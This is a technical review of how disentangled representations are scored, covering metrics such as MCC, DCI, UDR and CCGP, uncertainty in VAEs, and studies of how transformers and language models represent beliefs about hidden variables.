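Mahon and colleagues proposed two replacement scores. Single-neuron classification (SNC) is the accuracy with which the matched coordinate alone predicts a factor, adjusted so that guessing scores 0. Neuron knockout (NK) is the drop in a small neural network's accuracy when it is given every coordinate except the matched one. The three-coordinate code has the best possible SNC but an NK of 0.

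The trained models did poorly on both. For a β-VAE on 3D Shapes, a network that read the whole code predicted the factors with 99.8% accuracy, but the average SNC was 19.9%, and removing the matched coordinate lowered accuracy by only 8 points. However, a low NK can also result from harmless duplication, and Mahon and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy protects a network against the loss of a coordinate.

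To find out which scores predict something useful, researchers tested whether codes help a classifier recognise new combinations of familiar features. They removed every picture with a particular shape and size, trained the encoder and a classifier on the rest, and tested the classifier on the removed pictures. With β-VAE codes of 3D Shapes, the classifier's chance-adjusted accuracy at naming the shape was 33%, compared with 96% on randomly chosen test pictures. On dSprites, the classifier did no better than chance at naming the shape with any model's codes.

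| Score | Correlation with accuracy, all three datasets | 3D Shapes only |
|---|---|---|
| SNC | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| NK | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| MIG | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| D | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| C | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| SAP | 0.31 | 0.73 |

The case for the new scores is weaker than it looks from the first column. Mahon and colleagues say that performance on dSprites and MPI3D was never much above chance, so the combined figures partly reflect differences between datasets. On 3D Shapes alone, SNC was only slightly ahead of C and MIG, and NK was behind both.

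### A stress test with constructed codes

Research on identifiability relies heavily on MCC. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning from 2020 to 2025 and found that 25 used MCC, nine used R² and two used DCI. They then tested these scores more systematically than earlier critics had.

Their experiments involve no trained encoders. They draw factors at random from a chosen distribution and compute the code from them with a formula, so they know exactly how well the code separates the factors. A wrong score therefore cannot result from poor training or an unsuitable dataset. Most experiments used five factors, 1,000 samples and five repetitions. They tested four properties:

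1. Correlation between the factors should not change the score of a given code.
2. The score should be 1 if the code holds every factor that can vary independently, and lower if one of these is missing.
3. Extra coordinates should not change the score if the code recovers the same factors equally well.
4. A code unrelated to the factors should score about 0.

| Score | Correlated factors | Missing factors | Extra coordinates | Pure noise |
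|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| D | partly passes | partly passes | fails | partly passes |
| R² | passes | partly passes | fails | passes |
| MIG | fails | fails | fails | partly passes |

**Correlated factors.** Suppose two factors have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and the code is (z₁ + ½z₂, ½z₁ + z₂). The correlation between each factor and its matched coordinate, and therefore the MCC, is

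MCC = (1 + ρ/2) / √(5/4 + ρ).

This is 0.89 for independent factors and 0.99 when ρ is 0.9, and it approaches 1 as ρ does, even though the code mixes the factors in the same way at every value of ρ. Strong negative correlation also pushes it towards 1. D, in contrast, was close to 0 even for moderately mixed codes, and Joshi and colleagues object that such a code then looks the same as one that holds no information. This fault is less serious, because a mixed code does lack modularity, and the informativeness score can show whether it holds the factors.

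R² stayed at 1 because a linear readout can undo the mixture no matter how correlated the factors are. Joshi and colleagues therefore advise using R² when factors are correlated, but R² does not measure whether the coordinates separate the factors.

**Missing factors.** In this test, codes kept some of ten factors perfectly and dropped the rest. The MCC was 1.0 even when only one factor remained, because it averaged only over matched pairs. Dividing by all ten factors would have given 0.1. R² fell roughly in proportion to the number of factors kept, to about 0.5 for five out of ten.

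The paper proves that, with unlimited samples, D stays at 1 as factors are dropped, because a dropped factor contributes no importance and so has no weight in the average. But in the paper's own experiment, D falls steadily as factors are dropped. This may be because readouts fitted to limited samples assign some importance to coordinates even for factors they cannot predict.

Dropping a factor from the code loses no information if the remaining factors determine it. When the dropped factor was the cube of another, R² and D correctly stayed near 1. But when it depended on two others, as voltage depends on current and resistance, both scores fell as if the code had lost information. The readout had failed to learn the relationship, so a better readout might have avoided this error.

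**Extra coordinates.** Joshi and colleagues mixed five factors linearly into a growing number of coordinates. D rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 coordinates per factor to about 0.80 with ten, although the code was still a mixture. This is probably because, among many random mixtures, a few happen to consist mostly of one factor, and the readout relies on those. A much larger code can therefore score higher on D than a small one without being more disentangled.

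MCC was too low for codes that spread each factor over its own group of coordinates, such as the sine and cosine of an angle, even though each group still determined its factor. It fell from about 0.85 with two coordinates per factor to 0.65 with ten, while D correctly stayed near 1.

R² collapsed for a code that stored a distorted copy of each factor along with nonlinear combinations, such as the product of two factors. If the readout is linear, the low R² is fair, because such a code may have no accurate linear readout. The paper describes its readout as linear in some places and nonlinear in others, so this result is hard to interpret. The only extra coordinates that left every score unchanged were rescaled copies of single factors.

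**Pure noise.** When the code was random numbers and there were half as many coordinates as samples, the MCC was 0.83. The reason is that MCC searches for the best matches. In a sample of size n, the correlation between two unrelated variables is rarely exactly 0, and it has a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The largest of m such correlations, ignoring signs, is typically about

√(2 ln m / n),

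which sets a noise floor for the MCC when there are many more coordinates than factors. Using rank correlation instead gives the same floor.

The formula underestimates the error in small samples. Joshi and colleagues compare the measured 0.83 with the formula's prediction of 0.48 for ten coordinates and 20 samples. They also say that the ratio m/n determines the error and that MCC is unreliable when this ratio is above 0.1. Their formula does not quite support this rule, because with 500 coordinates and 1,000 samples the ratio is again one half but the floor is only 0.11. For a language model with 4,096 coordinates and 400 samples, the floor is about 0.20. A random code can therefore get a substantial MCC, but the figure of 0.83 does not apply to every code with the same ratio.

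R² stayed near 0 for noise because researchers compute it on examples the readout has not seen, where chance patterns from the training examples don't help. D was somewhat too high with few samples.

The study does not cover discrete factors, such as the shape in dSprites, or stochastic encoders, which produce partly random codes for a given input, as a VAE does during training. Joshi and colleagues also leave open how often these errors occur with trained encoders. The constructed codes prove that the errors are possible, but trained codes may be less extreme.

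### Scoring without labelled factors

All of these scores require labels for the true factors. Reconstruction error was a poor substitute in Locatello and colleagues' experiment, so researchers looked for other ways to evaluate models without labels.

Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, compared separate training runs. They assumed that disentangled codes of the same data resemble one another, whereas entangled codes differ from run to run. They based this on a theory that VAEs tend to separate factors by how much each one changes the pixels, which would lead successful runs to the same axes. Their method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), has four steps:

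1. Train several models with the same settings but different random seeds.
2. Pair each model with some of the others.
3. For each pair, measure how similar every coordinate of one code is to every coordinate of the other, ignoring signs. For each informative coordinate, square its highest similarity and divide by the sum of its similarities. Average the results over both codes.
4. Give each model the median of its scores from all its pairs.

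If two runs both learn the separate toy code, even in a different order, each coordinate in one run perfectly matches one coordinate in the other, and the score is 1. If one run learns the separate code and the other learns the rotated code, every similarity is 0.71 and the score is 0.5/1.41, or about 0.35. But the score is also 1 if both runs learn the rotated code, so agreement between runs is evidence of disentanglement only if the theory about VAEs holds. Duan and colleagues accept that it may not hold for other kinds of model.

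UDR was tested on 5,400 models. On dSprites and 3D Shapes, its average rank correlation with four scores that use labels was 0.54 among models with the same settings and 0.60 across settings. The label-based scores' average rank correlation with one another was only slightly higher, at 0.67.

Unlike labelled scores, UDR does not require a fixed list of factors. A labelled score may penalise a code for describing colour by hue and saturation when the labels use red, green and blue. UDR allows either description if the runs agree. However, it does not penalise missing factors, and models that learn fewer factors often score higher. It also cannot identify a single good run among many bad ones. *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (2022) proposed another method for choosing VAEs without labels, based on the same line of theory.

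Another approach is to have a model supply the labels. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (Barami, Berman and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of video, audio and time series whose videos can be labelled by a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. The model describes the differences between pairs of samples, a language model groups the descriptions into factors such as hair colour, and the vision-language model then labels each sample. Researchers can also use the vision-language model to test disentanglement. They swap part of the code between two videos, decode the result, and have the model label it to check whether only the intended factor has changed.

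On 100 samples from real videos of people talking, the labels matched human labels 100% of the time for sex, 92% for background and 84% for hair colour, but only 72% for lighting and 63% for shirt colour. With such labels, even a perfect code for shirt colour would appear wrong more than a third of the time. The method also depends on factors that the model can describe in words, although users can add any it misses.

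Barami and colleagues also ranked disentanglement methods using the model's labels. On two sets of simple rendered videos, the rankings almost matched those from the true labels. There is no comparable test on real videos. On those, the best method produced blurry pictures and failed to separate the person's sex from the background. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) says that the field still lacks a general way to evaluate disentanglement when nobody can define the true factors precisely.

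### Choosing and checking a score

The right score depends on the claim. Researchers can show that a simple readout exists, as Bengio's 2017 sentence requires, by reporting linear R² for each factor on unseen examples. MCC and MIG are poor tests of this claim because they also require separate coordinates. D is more suitable for the claim that each coordinate holds only one factor, provided that researchers name the readout and also report informativeness. MCC suits a claim of one-to-one recovery when the factors are independent and there are as many coordinates as factors. Joshi and colleagues consider MCC, D and R² all reliable in that setting.

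Joshi and colleagues also recommend computing every score for a random code with the same numbers of coordinates, factors and samples. An MCC of 0.6 means little if a random code scores 0.5. Scoring a deliberate mixture of the true factors can reveal the error caused by correlated factors, which a random code does not. If the mixture scores about as high as the trained code, the score is no evidence that the trained code separates the factors.

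The number of samples needed depends on the score and the size of the code. In the experiments with five factors, MCC usually settled by 100 samples, while D and R² needed about 500. With only 50 samples, the R² of a code that distorted each factor separately had a standard deviation of about 0.35 between repetitions, and MIG could not be computed. Carbonneau and colleagues found that 1,000 samples gave fair estimates of most scores for codes of moderate size. They advise computing each score several times and reporting its standard deviation, since random sampling and the fitting of readouts can change the result for the same code.

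## Selecting the uncertainty about a factor

The scores in the previous sections compare a code with the true values of the factors. Bengio (2017) also allows the transformation to return the uncertainty about a factor. Testing this requires comparing the code with what the observation reveals about the factor, which may not be enough to determine its true value.

### Beliefs and best guesses

Suppose half of the toy pictures are clear and half are foggy, and in fog the more likely size is right 80% of the time. The belief that the square is large is then 0 or 1 for a clear picture and 0.2 or 0.8 for a foggy one. A code that stores this number also gives the best guess, which is "large" whenever the number is above ½. The belief can't be recovered from the best guess alone, because "large" may come from a clear picture, where the belief is 1, or a foggy one, where it is 0.8.

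A readout can still turn the best guess into a probability. The guess is right for 90% of pictures, so a readout trained on it learns to assign it a probability of 90% every time, which is too low for clear pictures and too high for foggy ones. This leaves an average of 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the size, compared with 0.36 bits for a readout of the belief. Both readouts pick the right size 90% of the time, so their accuracy doesn't show this difference.

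R² can also be low for a correct readout. For the foggy pictures alone, a readout that returns exactly the right belief has an R² of only 0.36 against the true size, because the pixels do not determine the size. Its R² against the correct belief is 1. Researchers who test for beliefs therefore often generate data from a known process, compute the correct belief for each observation with Bayes' rule, and fit the readout to that belief.

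The way the code stores the belief determines whether the readout is linear. A belief b of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, and its log-odds are ln(b/(1 − b)) = 1.39. Log-odds are convenient because independent pieces of evidence add up. Starting from even odds, two independent foggy views that each favour "large" by 4 to 1 give log-odds of 2.77, or a belief of 0.94. If a code stores log-odds, recovering the probability exactly takes a logistic readout rather than a linear one.

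### The variance of a VAE coordinate

A VAE's encoder gives each coordinate a mean and a variance, which resemble a best guess and the uncertainty about it. The variance approximates the spread of coordinate values from which the decoder could plausibly have produced the picture. Even when a coordinate corresponds to size, its variance measures uncertainty about the size only if the decoder correctly models the noise in the pictures and the encoder's approximation is good.

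A small example shows how this can fail. Suppose the decoder produces a single pixel with brightness x = wc + noise, where c is the coordinate and the noise has variance v. The variance that maximises the VAE's training objective is

σ² = 1 / (1 + w²/v).

With w = 3 and v = 1, this is 0.1. The brightness x does not appear in the formula, so every picture gets the same variance, foggy or not. The variance can depend on fog only if the decoder's model of the picture does, for example if w shrinks as the fog thickens. In a β-VAE, which multiplies the penalty on the code by β, the formula becomes 1/(1 + w²/(βv)). With β = 4 and the same decoder, the variance rises to 0.31, although the pictures contain as much evidence as before.

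*Remedying uncertainty representations in visual inference through Explaining-Away Variational Autoencoders* (2024) reports a failure of this sort on patches of natural images. As contrast falls, the orientation of edges becomes harder to see, so the uncertainty should grow. At zero contrast it should return to its prior value, the uncertainty before any picture is seen. A variance at that value would indicate that the factor is unobserved, which is Bengio's further case. In standard VAEs, the variance did not fall as contrast rose, and it did not approach its prior value as contrast neared zero. Estimating the training objective from several random draws of the code instead of one did not help. In the paper's modified VAE, uncertainty did fall as contrast rose.

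The usual bell curve also has only one peak. If a square is hidden behind one of two posts, a single bell curve for its position must either leave out one post or give probability to the impossible positions between them.

### Scores that use the whole distribution

Most disentanglement scores use each distribution's mean as the code and discard the variance, though the original version of MIG does not. Do and Tran (2019), in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, list SAP, the DCI scores and Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score among those that discard it.

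The choice can greatly change a score. Suppose a coordinate has mean 0.1 for large squares and −0.1 for small ones, with the same variance of 0.99. The mean determines the size and carries 1 bit about it, while a random draw carries about 0.007 bits. Both figures are correct. Someone who uses the means as the code can recover the size, but the decoder receives random draws during training and gets almost no information about size from this coordinate.

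Do and Tran measure how informative a coordinate is by its mutual information with the picture, I(x; cᵢ), using the whole distribution. If the coordinate's values over all pictures follow a standard normal distribution, a variance of 0.1 for each picture gives 1.66 bits of mutual information, and a variance of 0.99 gives 0.007 bits. An informative coordinate therefore usually has a small variance for each picture.

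Their score WSEPIN measures what each coordinate adds to the others:

WSEPIN = Σᵢ ρᵢ I(x; cᵢ | all other coordinates),

where ρᵢ is the coordinate's share of the total informativeness. The weights ensure that adding coordinates of pure noise does not lower the score. For the toy codes, WSEPIN is 1 bit for the separate code, ½ for the rotated code and ⅓ for the duplicated code, in which neither copy of the size adds anything to the other. It requires no labels, but it also gives the XOR code a full bit, because the factors do not appear in the formula.

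Do and Tran found a similar weakness in trained networks. β-VAEs with a strong penalty had the highest WSEPIN, but the coordinates of FactorVAEs usually matched the true factors better. They concluded that a proper evaluation needs the true factors, so they proposed JEMMIG and RMIG, which use them. RMIG is a version of MIG in which a picture's label can be a probability distribution over a factor's values, such as "80% large" for a foggy picture.

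None of these scores measure whether the encoder's uncertainty is correct. An encoder that gives foggy pictures a small variance has higher informativeness than one whose variance correctly grows in fog, because its samples contain more information about which picture it received.

### Noise and lack of data

Fog limits what any network can infer from a picture. A network may also be uncertain because it has learned from too few examples. For instance, a network trained only on squares has little basis for judging the size of a triangle. Training it on triangles too would reduce this uncertainty, but not the uncertainty due to fog.

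A VAE's learned variances do not reliably cover the lack of data. *Laplacian Autoencoders for Learning Stochastic Representations* (2022) examined the variance that a VAE's decoder gives to each pixel of handwritten digits. The variance was high for details such as edges, but it was smallest far from the training data, where the network had the least to go on. The paper proposes learning a distribution over the network's weights instead of a single set. Different weights that fit the training data about equally well can disagree about unfamiliar inputs, and the amount of disagreement indicates how much the data leave open. When the paper applied a simple version of this to an already trained autoencoder, it detected unfamiliar inputs well, but its uncertainty about familiar ones was poorly calibrated. (Calibrated probabilities match frequencies, so that claims made with 80% confidence are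 true 80% of the time.)

Uncertainty about pixels also differs from uncertainty about factors. *Variational Sparse Paired Autoencoders (vsPAIR) for Inverse Problems and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reconstructed partly corrupted images 30 times each and compared how much the pixels varied in corrupted and intact regions. It found that the ratio seemed to be a property of variational methods in general, not a benefit of its own design. The paper notes that such a measure doesn't show whether the uncertainty matches an ambiguity in what the image depicts. For example, the pixels in a damaged patch of background may be very uncertain even when the object's size is clear.

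### Joint and factored beliefs

The foggy picture could show either a small square on the left or a large one on the right, so we can infer only that s = p. A joint belief assigns a probability to each of the four pictures. A factored belief consists of one distribution for size and another for position, and its probability for each picture is the product of the two.

| Picture | Joint belief | Factored belief |
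|---|---|---|
| small, left | ½ | ¼ |
| small, right | 0 | ¼ |
| large, left | 0 | ¼ |
| large, right | ½ | ¼ |

The joint belief has an entropy of 1 bit and the factored belief has 2 bits, so keeping the beliefs separate loses 1 bit of information. This loss, called the total correlation, equals the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy. It matters when more evidence arrives, because learning the size determines the position under the joint belief but not under the factored one.

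A factored belief needs fewer numbers than a joint belief. For two binary factors, a factored belief needs two numbers and a joint belief needs three (the fourth follows because probabilities add up to 1). The gap widens quickly as factors are added. When every picture is clear, the joint belief is the one-hot toy code and the factored belief amounts to the separate code.

Both kinds of belief have a linear readout for each factor. With a joint belief, as with the one-hot code, the readout only has to add up the right coordinates. We therefore cannot determine which kind of belief a code represents from accurate linear readouts of separate beliefs.

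The amount of information lost also depends on the choice of factors. If the factors are position and "size XOR position", the observation s = p fixes the XOR at 0 and leaves the position at even odds, so separate beliefs about the two factors lose no information. But learning only that the square is small makes the XOR equal to the position, and separate beliefs then lose one bit. The factors a learner can treat separately therefore depend on the kind of evidence it usually receives.

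A code can also keep a link between factors by representing their common cause. If a hidden switch sets both size and position, a belief about the switch is enough to predict that the two will agree. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) tested this in small networks trained on artificial data in which a hidden cause affects several variables. After the network had observed one variable, the paper changed the part of the code that held the belief about the cause. The predictions for the cause and for the other, unobserved variable both shifted as Bayes' rule prescribes.

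### Five hidden processes

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested which kind of belief trained networks hold. Transformers are the networks behind most current language models. They read a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and learn to predict the next one. In 2024, some of the same researchers had found that transformers trained on the output of a hidden Markov model contain a linear code for the correct belief about its state. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. After symbol x, the belief b changes to

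b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) Tₓ(i, j) / Σᵢ Σₖ b(i) Tₓ(i, k),

where Tₓ(i, j) is the probability that the process in state i emits x and moves to state j.

The new experiments ran five processes in parallel. Three of them each had three hidden states and emitted one of three symbols at a time. The other two were based on quantum systems and each emitted one of four symbols at a time. These two have no finite set of hidden states, but for each one, three numbers summarise everything its past symbols reveal about its future. Each combination of five symbols became a single token, giving 3³ × 4² = 432 possible tokens, and nothing in the data marked a token as a combination.

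The three numbers for each process must satisfy one constraint, such as adding up to 1, so they vary in two dimensions. A factored belief therefore varies in 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions and a joint belief in 3⁵ − 1 = 242. Linear readouts recovered the belief about each process accurately, but they would do so whether the network represented a factored or a joint belief. So the researchers counted how many dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's activations. A joint belief would need 135 dimensions by this measure rather than 242, because some of the 242 vary very little.

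| | Dimensions for 95% of the variance |
|---|---|
| Factored belief, predicted | 10 |
| Joint belief, predicted | 135 |
| Transformer before training | about 100 |
| Transformer after training | 11 |

The main model had only 120 activations at each layer, too few to represent the full joint belief. That limit might have been why it factored the belief, but a model with 480 activations per layer gave similar results.

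To find the directions the network used for each process, Shai and colleagues varied that process's symbols while holding the other four sequences fixed. The dimensions of the five sets of directions added up to 14, and together the sets spanned 12, so they were nearly orthogonal (at right angles). Before training, they overlapped heavily. The trained network separated them in the vectors it assigned to individual tokens, before any further processing.

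In a second experiment, the processes formed a chain in which each one depended on the symbols of the earlier ones. The network again used about 10 dimensions. Each token determined all five symbols, so the correct beliefs about the processes still had no links between them despite the chain.

The researchers then made a factored belief lossy by replacing the true token with a random one with probability ε. A token that fits what one process was likely to do is more likely to be genuine, which makes its other four symbols more credible too. The correct beliefs about the five processes therefore become linked.

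As a simplified case, suppose a message names one of the four toy pictures, all equally likely beforehand, and half the time it names a wrong one. Keeping separate beliefs about size and position then loses only 0.04 bits. With five factors that take three values each, the loss is 1.3 bits for the same amount of noise.

At every noise level, the transformers' representations first occupied about 10 dimensions, within a few hundred training steps, and occupied more only later. When ε was 0.05 or less, they stayed close to the factored form throughout. With more noise, they gradually expanded but remained closer to the factored form than to the joint one. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers are biased towards factoring, even when it makes predictions worse.

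Part of this bias may come from the form of the output. A transformer computes the logarithm of each token's probability from a weighted sum of its final activations. If the processes are independent, the log probability of a combination is the sum of the log probabilities of its five symbols, so the network can compute it by adding a separate contribution for each process. Older recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a summary forward, showed a weaker effect. A small one used about 10 dimensions, but one twice as wide used about 16.

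The experiments also cannot distinguish beliefs about hidden states from predictions of the next symbols, because the two correspond one to one in all five processes. The models were small and the data were synthetic. Shai and colleagues consider it plausible that larger models also factor their beliefs, since a joint belief about many factors would not fit in any network.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) trained a small transformer on five processes of the same types and found less separation. Directions that best displayed one process usually displayed others too. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier result, because Levinson chose the directions by how much the activations varied along them, and such directions can have components in several orthogonal subspaces when the subspaces have similar variances.

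### A hidden variable planted in text

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) looked for beliefs in a network trained on more realistic data. The language model Gemma-2-2B generated ordinary-looking text while Jerpelea nudged its activations along one of eight unrelated directions. The direction in use was the hidden variable. It stayed the same from one token to the next with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring of eight, so each direction lasted about 20 tokens on average. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer, the student, on about 102 million tokens of this text.

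An ideal observer who knew the ring and the writer's probabilities could compute the correct belief with the formula above. Suppose the observer is certain of direction 2. Before the next token, the belief is 0.95 for direction 2 and 0.025 each for directions 1 and 3. If the next token is three times as likely under direction 3 as under either of the others, the belief in direction 3 rises to 0.07. A single token usually provides little evidence, so the belief has to build up over many tokens.

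The student did not have access to the writer's probabilities. Jerpelea fitted a linear readout from the student's activations to the ideal observer's beliefs and tested it on new documents. Jerpelea ran the same test on two control students, one trained on text without nudging and the other on text in which the direction changed just as often but could jump to any of the other seven directions.

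| | R² for the ideal belief | Accuracy in naming the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Student trained on the ring | 0.49 | 0.577 |
| Student trained on random jumps | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Ideal observer | 1 | 0.762 |

Guessing would be right one time in eight. The student trained on ordinary text did somewhat better than that, but its R² was low. Most of the main student's success therefore came from recognising the eight directions, which the random-jump student could also do. Jerpelea attributes the remaining 0.08 difference in R² between these two students to the main student's knowledge of which direction tends to follow which. The two were indistinguishable before the first change in each document, when that knowledge is useless.

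An R² of 0.49 leaves about half of the variance in the ideal belief unexplained. The student may have inferred the belief imperfectly or stored part of it in a form that a linear readout misses, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Jerpelea planted only one variable, so the experiment could not test whether a network keeps beliefs about several variables separate. Jerpelea also did not intervene on the belief to see whether the student used it.

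Jerpelea also studied how the student arranged the eight directions themselves, as distinct from how it stored beliefs about them. Averaging the activations for each direction gave eight points in the same order as the ring. Leftover information could have produced this order, because just after a change the activations may still reflect the previous direction, which is always a neighbour. When Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first change, a circle in ring order still explained 38% of the variance among the points. The true order fitted best out of 2,520 possible orders, but its fit was unremarkable in both controls.

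In an ordinary language model, nobody knows the hidden variables, so there is no correct belief to compare the model's with. Levinson searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose activity formed a triangle or a tetrahedron, the shapes that beliefs about three or four alternatives would take. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a longer vector with few non-zero entries. For 13 candidate groups, Levinson tested whether the position within the shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than any single feature. Five groups passed at least one of two versions of the test, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

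This is weak evidence for beliefs. If passing had nothing to do with whether a group was real or random, all three random groups would still fail about 29% of the time. A combination of features may also predict better than a single feature without representing probabilities. Levinson calls the findings preliminary and says confirming them would require text with reliable labels for the hidden variables.

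### Curved belief surfaces

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) asked whether linear readouts are enough for beliefs that a pretrained language model forms from its prompt. They gave Meta's small model Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The model has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, so its predicted distribution for the next number is easy to read. After about 100 numbers, this prediction closely matched the true distribution.

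As μ varied from 300 to 700 with σ fixed at 100, the model's activations traced a smooth, strongly curved path. Varying σ with μ fixed gave another curved path. Similar shapes appeared in other Llama models and in two other model families.

A linear classifier could still identify the mean from among nine values 50 apart, with an accuracy of 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last. But a readout trained to distinguish 300 from 350 became less accurate on pairs of values further along the curve. On a circle, for example, the line from the point at 0 degrees to the point at 10 degrees is perpendicular to the line from 90 to 100 degrees, so a direction that distinguishes the first pair cannot distinguish the second. Nine weighted sums, one for each value, are therefore enough to identify the mean, but no single direction tracks it over the whole range. Moving the activations in a straight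 line from the 300 group towards the 700 group also made the predicted distribution much wider, while moving them along the curve mostly preserved its width.

The mean and the spread did not occupy separate parts of the code either. If they did, the shift caused by changing μ and the shift caused by changing σ would add up:

c(μ, σ) ≈ c(μ₀, σ₀) + u(μ) + v(σ).

Sarfati and colleagues estimated u and v from the two paths and used them to predict the activations for other combinations, but the predictions were clearly inaccurate. Shai and colleagues, by contrast, found separate subspaces. The two results are only loosely comparable, because μ and σ describe a single distribution, while the five processes ran side by side.

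The spread σ describes how much the numbers vary, which is also different from the model's uncertainty about the mean. σ stays at 100 however many numbers the prompt contains, but the uncertainty about the mean shrinks as numbers accumulate. For an ideal observer, its standard deviation is about 100/√n after n numbers, or 10 after 100 numbers and about 3 after 1,000. The curved paths therefore mainly show how the model represents values that the prompt has already made fairly certain.

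One experiment came closer to measuring doubt. It gave the model 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, then switched to numbers with a mean of 700. The model's predicted mean moved quickly to the new value, while its predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. An observer who assumed that the distribution never changes would have adapted much more slowly, predicting a mean of about 336 after 100 new numbers. But an observer who expected occasional switches would also have adapted quickly, so the comparison does not show whether the model updated correctly. All the prompts were lists of numbers, and Sarfati and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to ordinary language, where continuously varying factors are harder to find.

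## Abstract factors and readouts that carry over to new conditions

A readout can work well in the conditions it was trained on and fail in others, as Sarfati and colleagues found with lists of numbers. Neuroscientists test for this kind of failure, and they call a variable abstract if readouts for it carry over to new conditions. Bengio's 2017 sentence also refers to "abstract factors", but "abstract" usually has a different meaning in machine learning.

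### Two meanings of "abstract"

In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent call a concept more abstract when it responds less to small changes in the input. A picture still shows a car after the car moves a few pixels or the light dims, so concepts like this are highly nonlinear functions of the pixels. Abstractness in this sense concerns which variable a code represents.

Neuroscientists use "abstract" to describe how a code represents a variable. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) say that a variable is in an abstract format when a linear readout for it generalises to combinations of the other variables that the readout was not trained on.

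A variable can be abstract in one sense and not in the other. Whether a block falls off the table is far removed from the pixels, but a network might store it along a different direction for every arrangement of blocks, so a readout fitted to one arrangement would fail on others. The brightness of a single pixel is concrete, but a code that stores it in its own coordinate represents it in an abstract format.

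### Training in some conditions and testing in others

Cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP) is the measure that goes with the second meaning. To compute it, researchers train a linear classifier on some conditions, test it on the others, and average the accuracy over the possible choices of training conditions. An ordinary test of a readout instead holds back some examples of every condition.

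We can train a readout for size on the toy codes of the two pictures with the square on the left, then test it on the codes of the two with the square on the right. Bernardi and colleagues use the classifier that leaves the widest margin between the two groups. With one training picture of each size, this classifier labels a new picture with the size of the training picture whose code is closer.

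In the XOR code, the small training picture has the code (0, 0) and the large one has (1, 0). The small square on the right has the code (1, 1), which is closer to the large training picture, and the large square on the right has (0, 1), which is closer to the small one. The readout misclassifies both because the direction from small to large reverses when the square moves. In the one-hot code, each test picture is equally far from both training pictures, so the readout performs at chance.

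The parallelism score measures these directions without training a classifier. Pair each condition on one side of the distinction with a condition on the other side, and let vᵢ be the difference between the average codes of pair i, scaled to length 1. The score is the average cosine of the angle between these vectors, using the pairing that makes it largest:

PS = max over pairings of the average of vᵢ · vⱼ, for i ≠ j.

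| Code | Accuracy for size, trained on the left and tested on the right | Average over all four training pairs | Parallelism score for size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 100% | 75% | 1 |
| Rotated | 100% | 75% | 1 |
| Duplicated | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| XOR | 0% | 0% | −1 |
| One-hot | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The one-hot code fails the test, although it passes an ordinary linear test because a linear readout can produce any labelling of the four pictures from it. The test is also passed by the rotated code, which fails on D, MIG and the other coordinate-based scores. Rotating a code preserves the distances between its points, so it cannot change CCGP.

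The middle column shows a weakness of very small designs. Two of the four training pairs differ in both size and position, such as "small, left" and "large, right". These pairs don't show which difference matters, so even the separate code drops to chance on them. The duplicated code does better only because size counts twice in its distances. More training conditions solve the problem. With three binary factors in separate coordinates, a classifier trained on three of the four pictures of each size always classifies the remaining two correctly.

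CCGP is stricter than a linear readout in another way. The code (c₁, c₂) = (s + 2p, p), where s is a square's size and p is its position, is an invertible linear mix of the factors. c₁ − 2c₂ recovers the size exactly, and the parallelism score for size is 1. But a readout trained on the left classifies a square as large when c₁ is above ½. On the right c₁ is 2 or 3, so the readout classifies both squares as large. Bernardi and colleagues warn that parallel directions do not guarantee generalisation when the directions for different variables are far from perpendicular.

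A code that generalises perfectly can still be inflexible. For example, no linear readout can recover "size XOR position" from the separate code. Bernardi and colleagues measure this kind of flexibility by shattering dimensionality, which is the average accuracy of linear readouts over every way of splitting the conditions into two equal groups. A code can be flexible and also generalise perfectly. If we add a third coordinate to the separate code, equal to ½ when "size XOR position" is 1 and to 0 otherwise, linear readouts can recover all three variables. A size readout trained on the left still makes no errors on the right, even though the parallelism score falls to 0.6.

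### Monkeys, people and a digit classifier

Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus, anterior cingulate cortex and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. For two of the images, a correct response earned a reward. The correct response to every image switched without warning after 50 to 70 trials, so the monkey had to keep track of which of two sets of rules, or contexts, applied. After a switch, the monkeys performed above chance on images they had not yet seen under the new rules, so they were inferring the context rather than relearning each image.

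Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. Just before the neurons responded to a new image, ordinary linear readouts could decode most of these splits in all three areas, but CCGP was above chance for very few of them. CCGP was highest for context and for whether the previous trial was rewarded. The two frontal areas also represented the previous action in an abstract format. In the hippocampus, a readout could decode the previous action but did not generalise.

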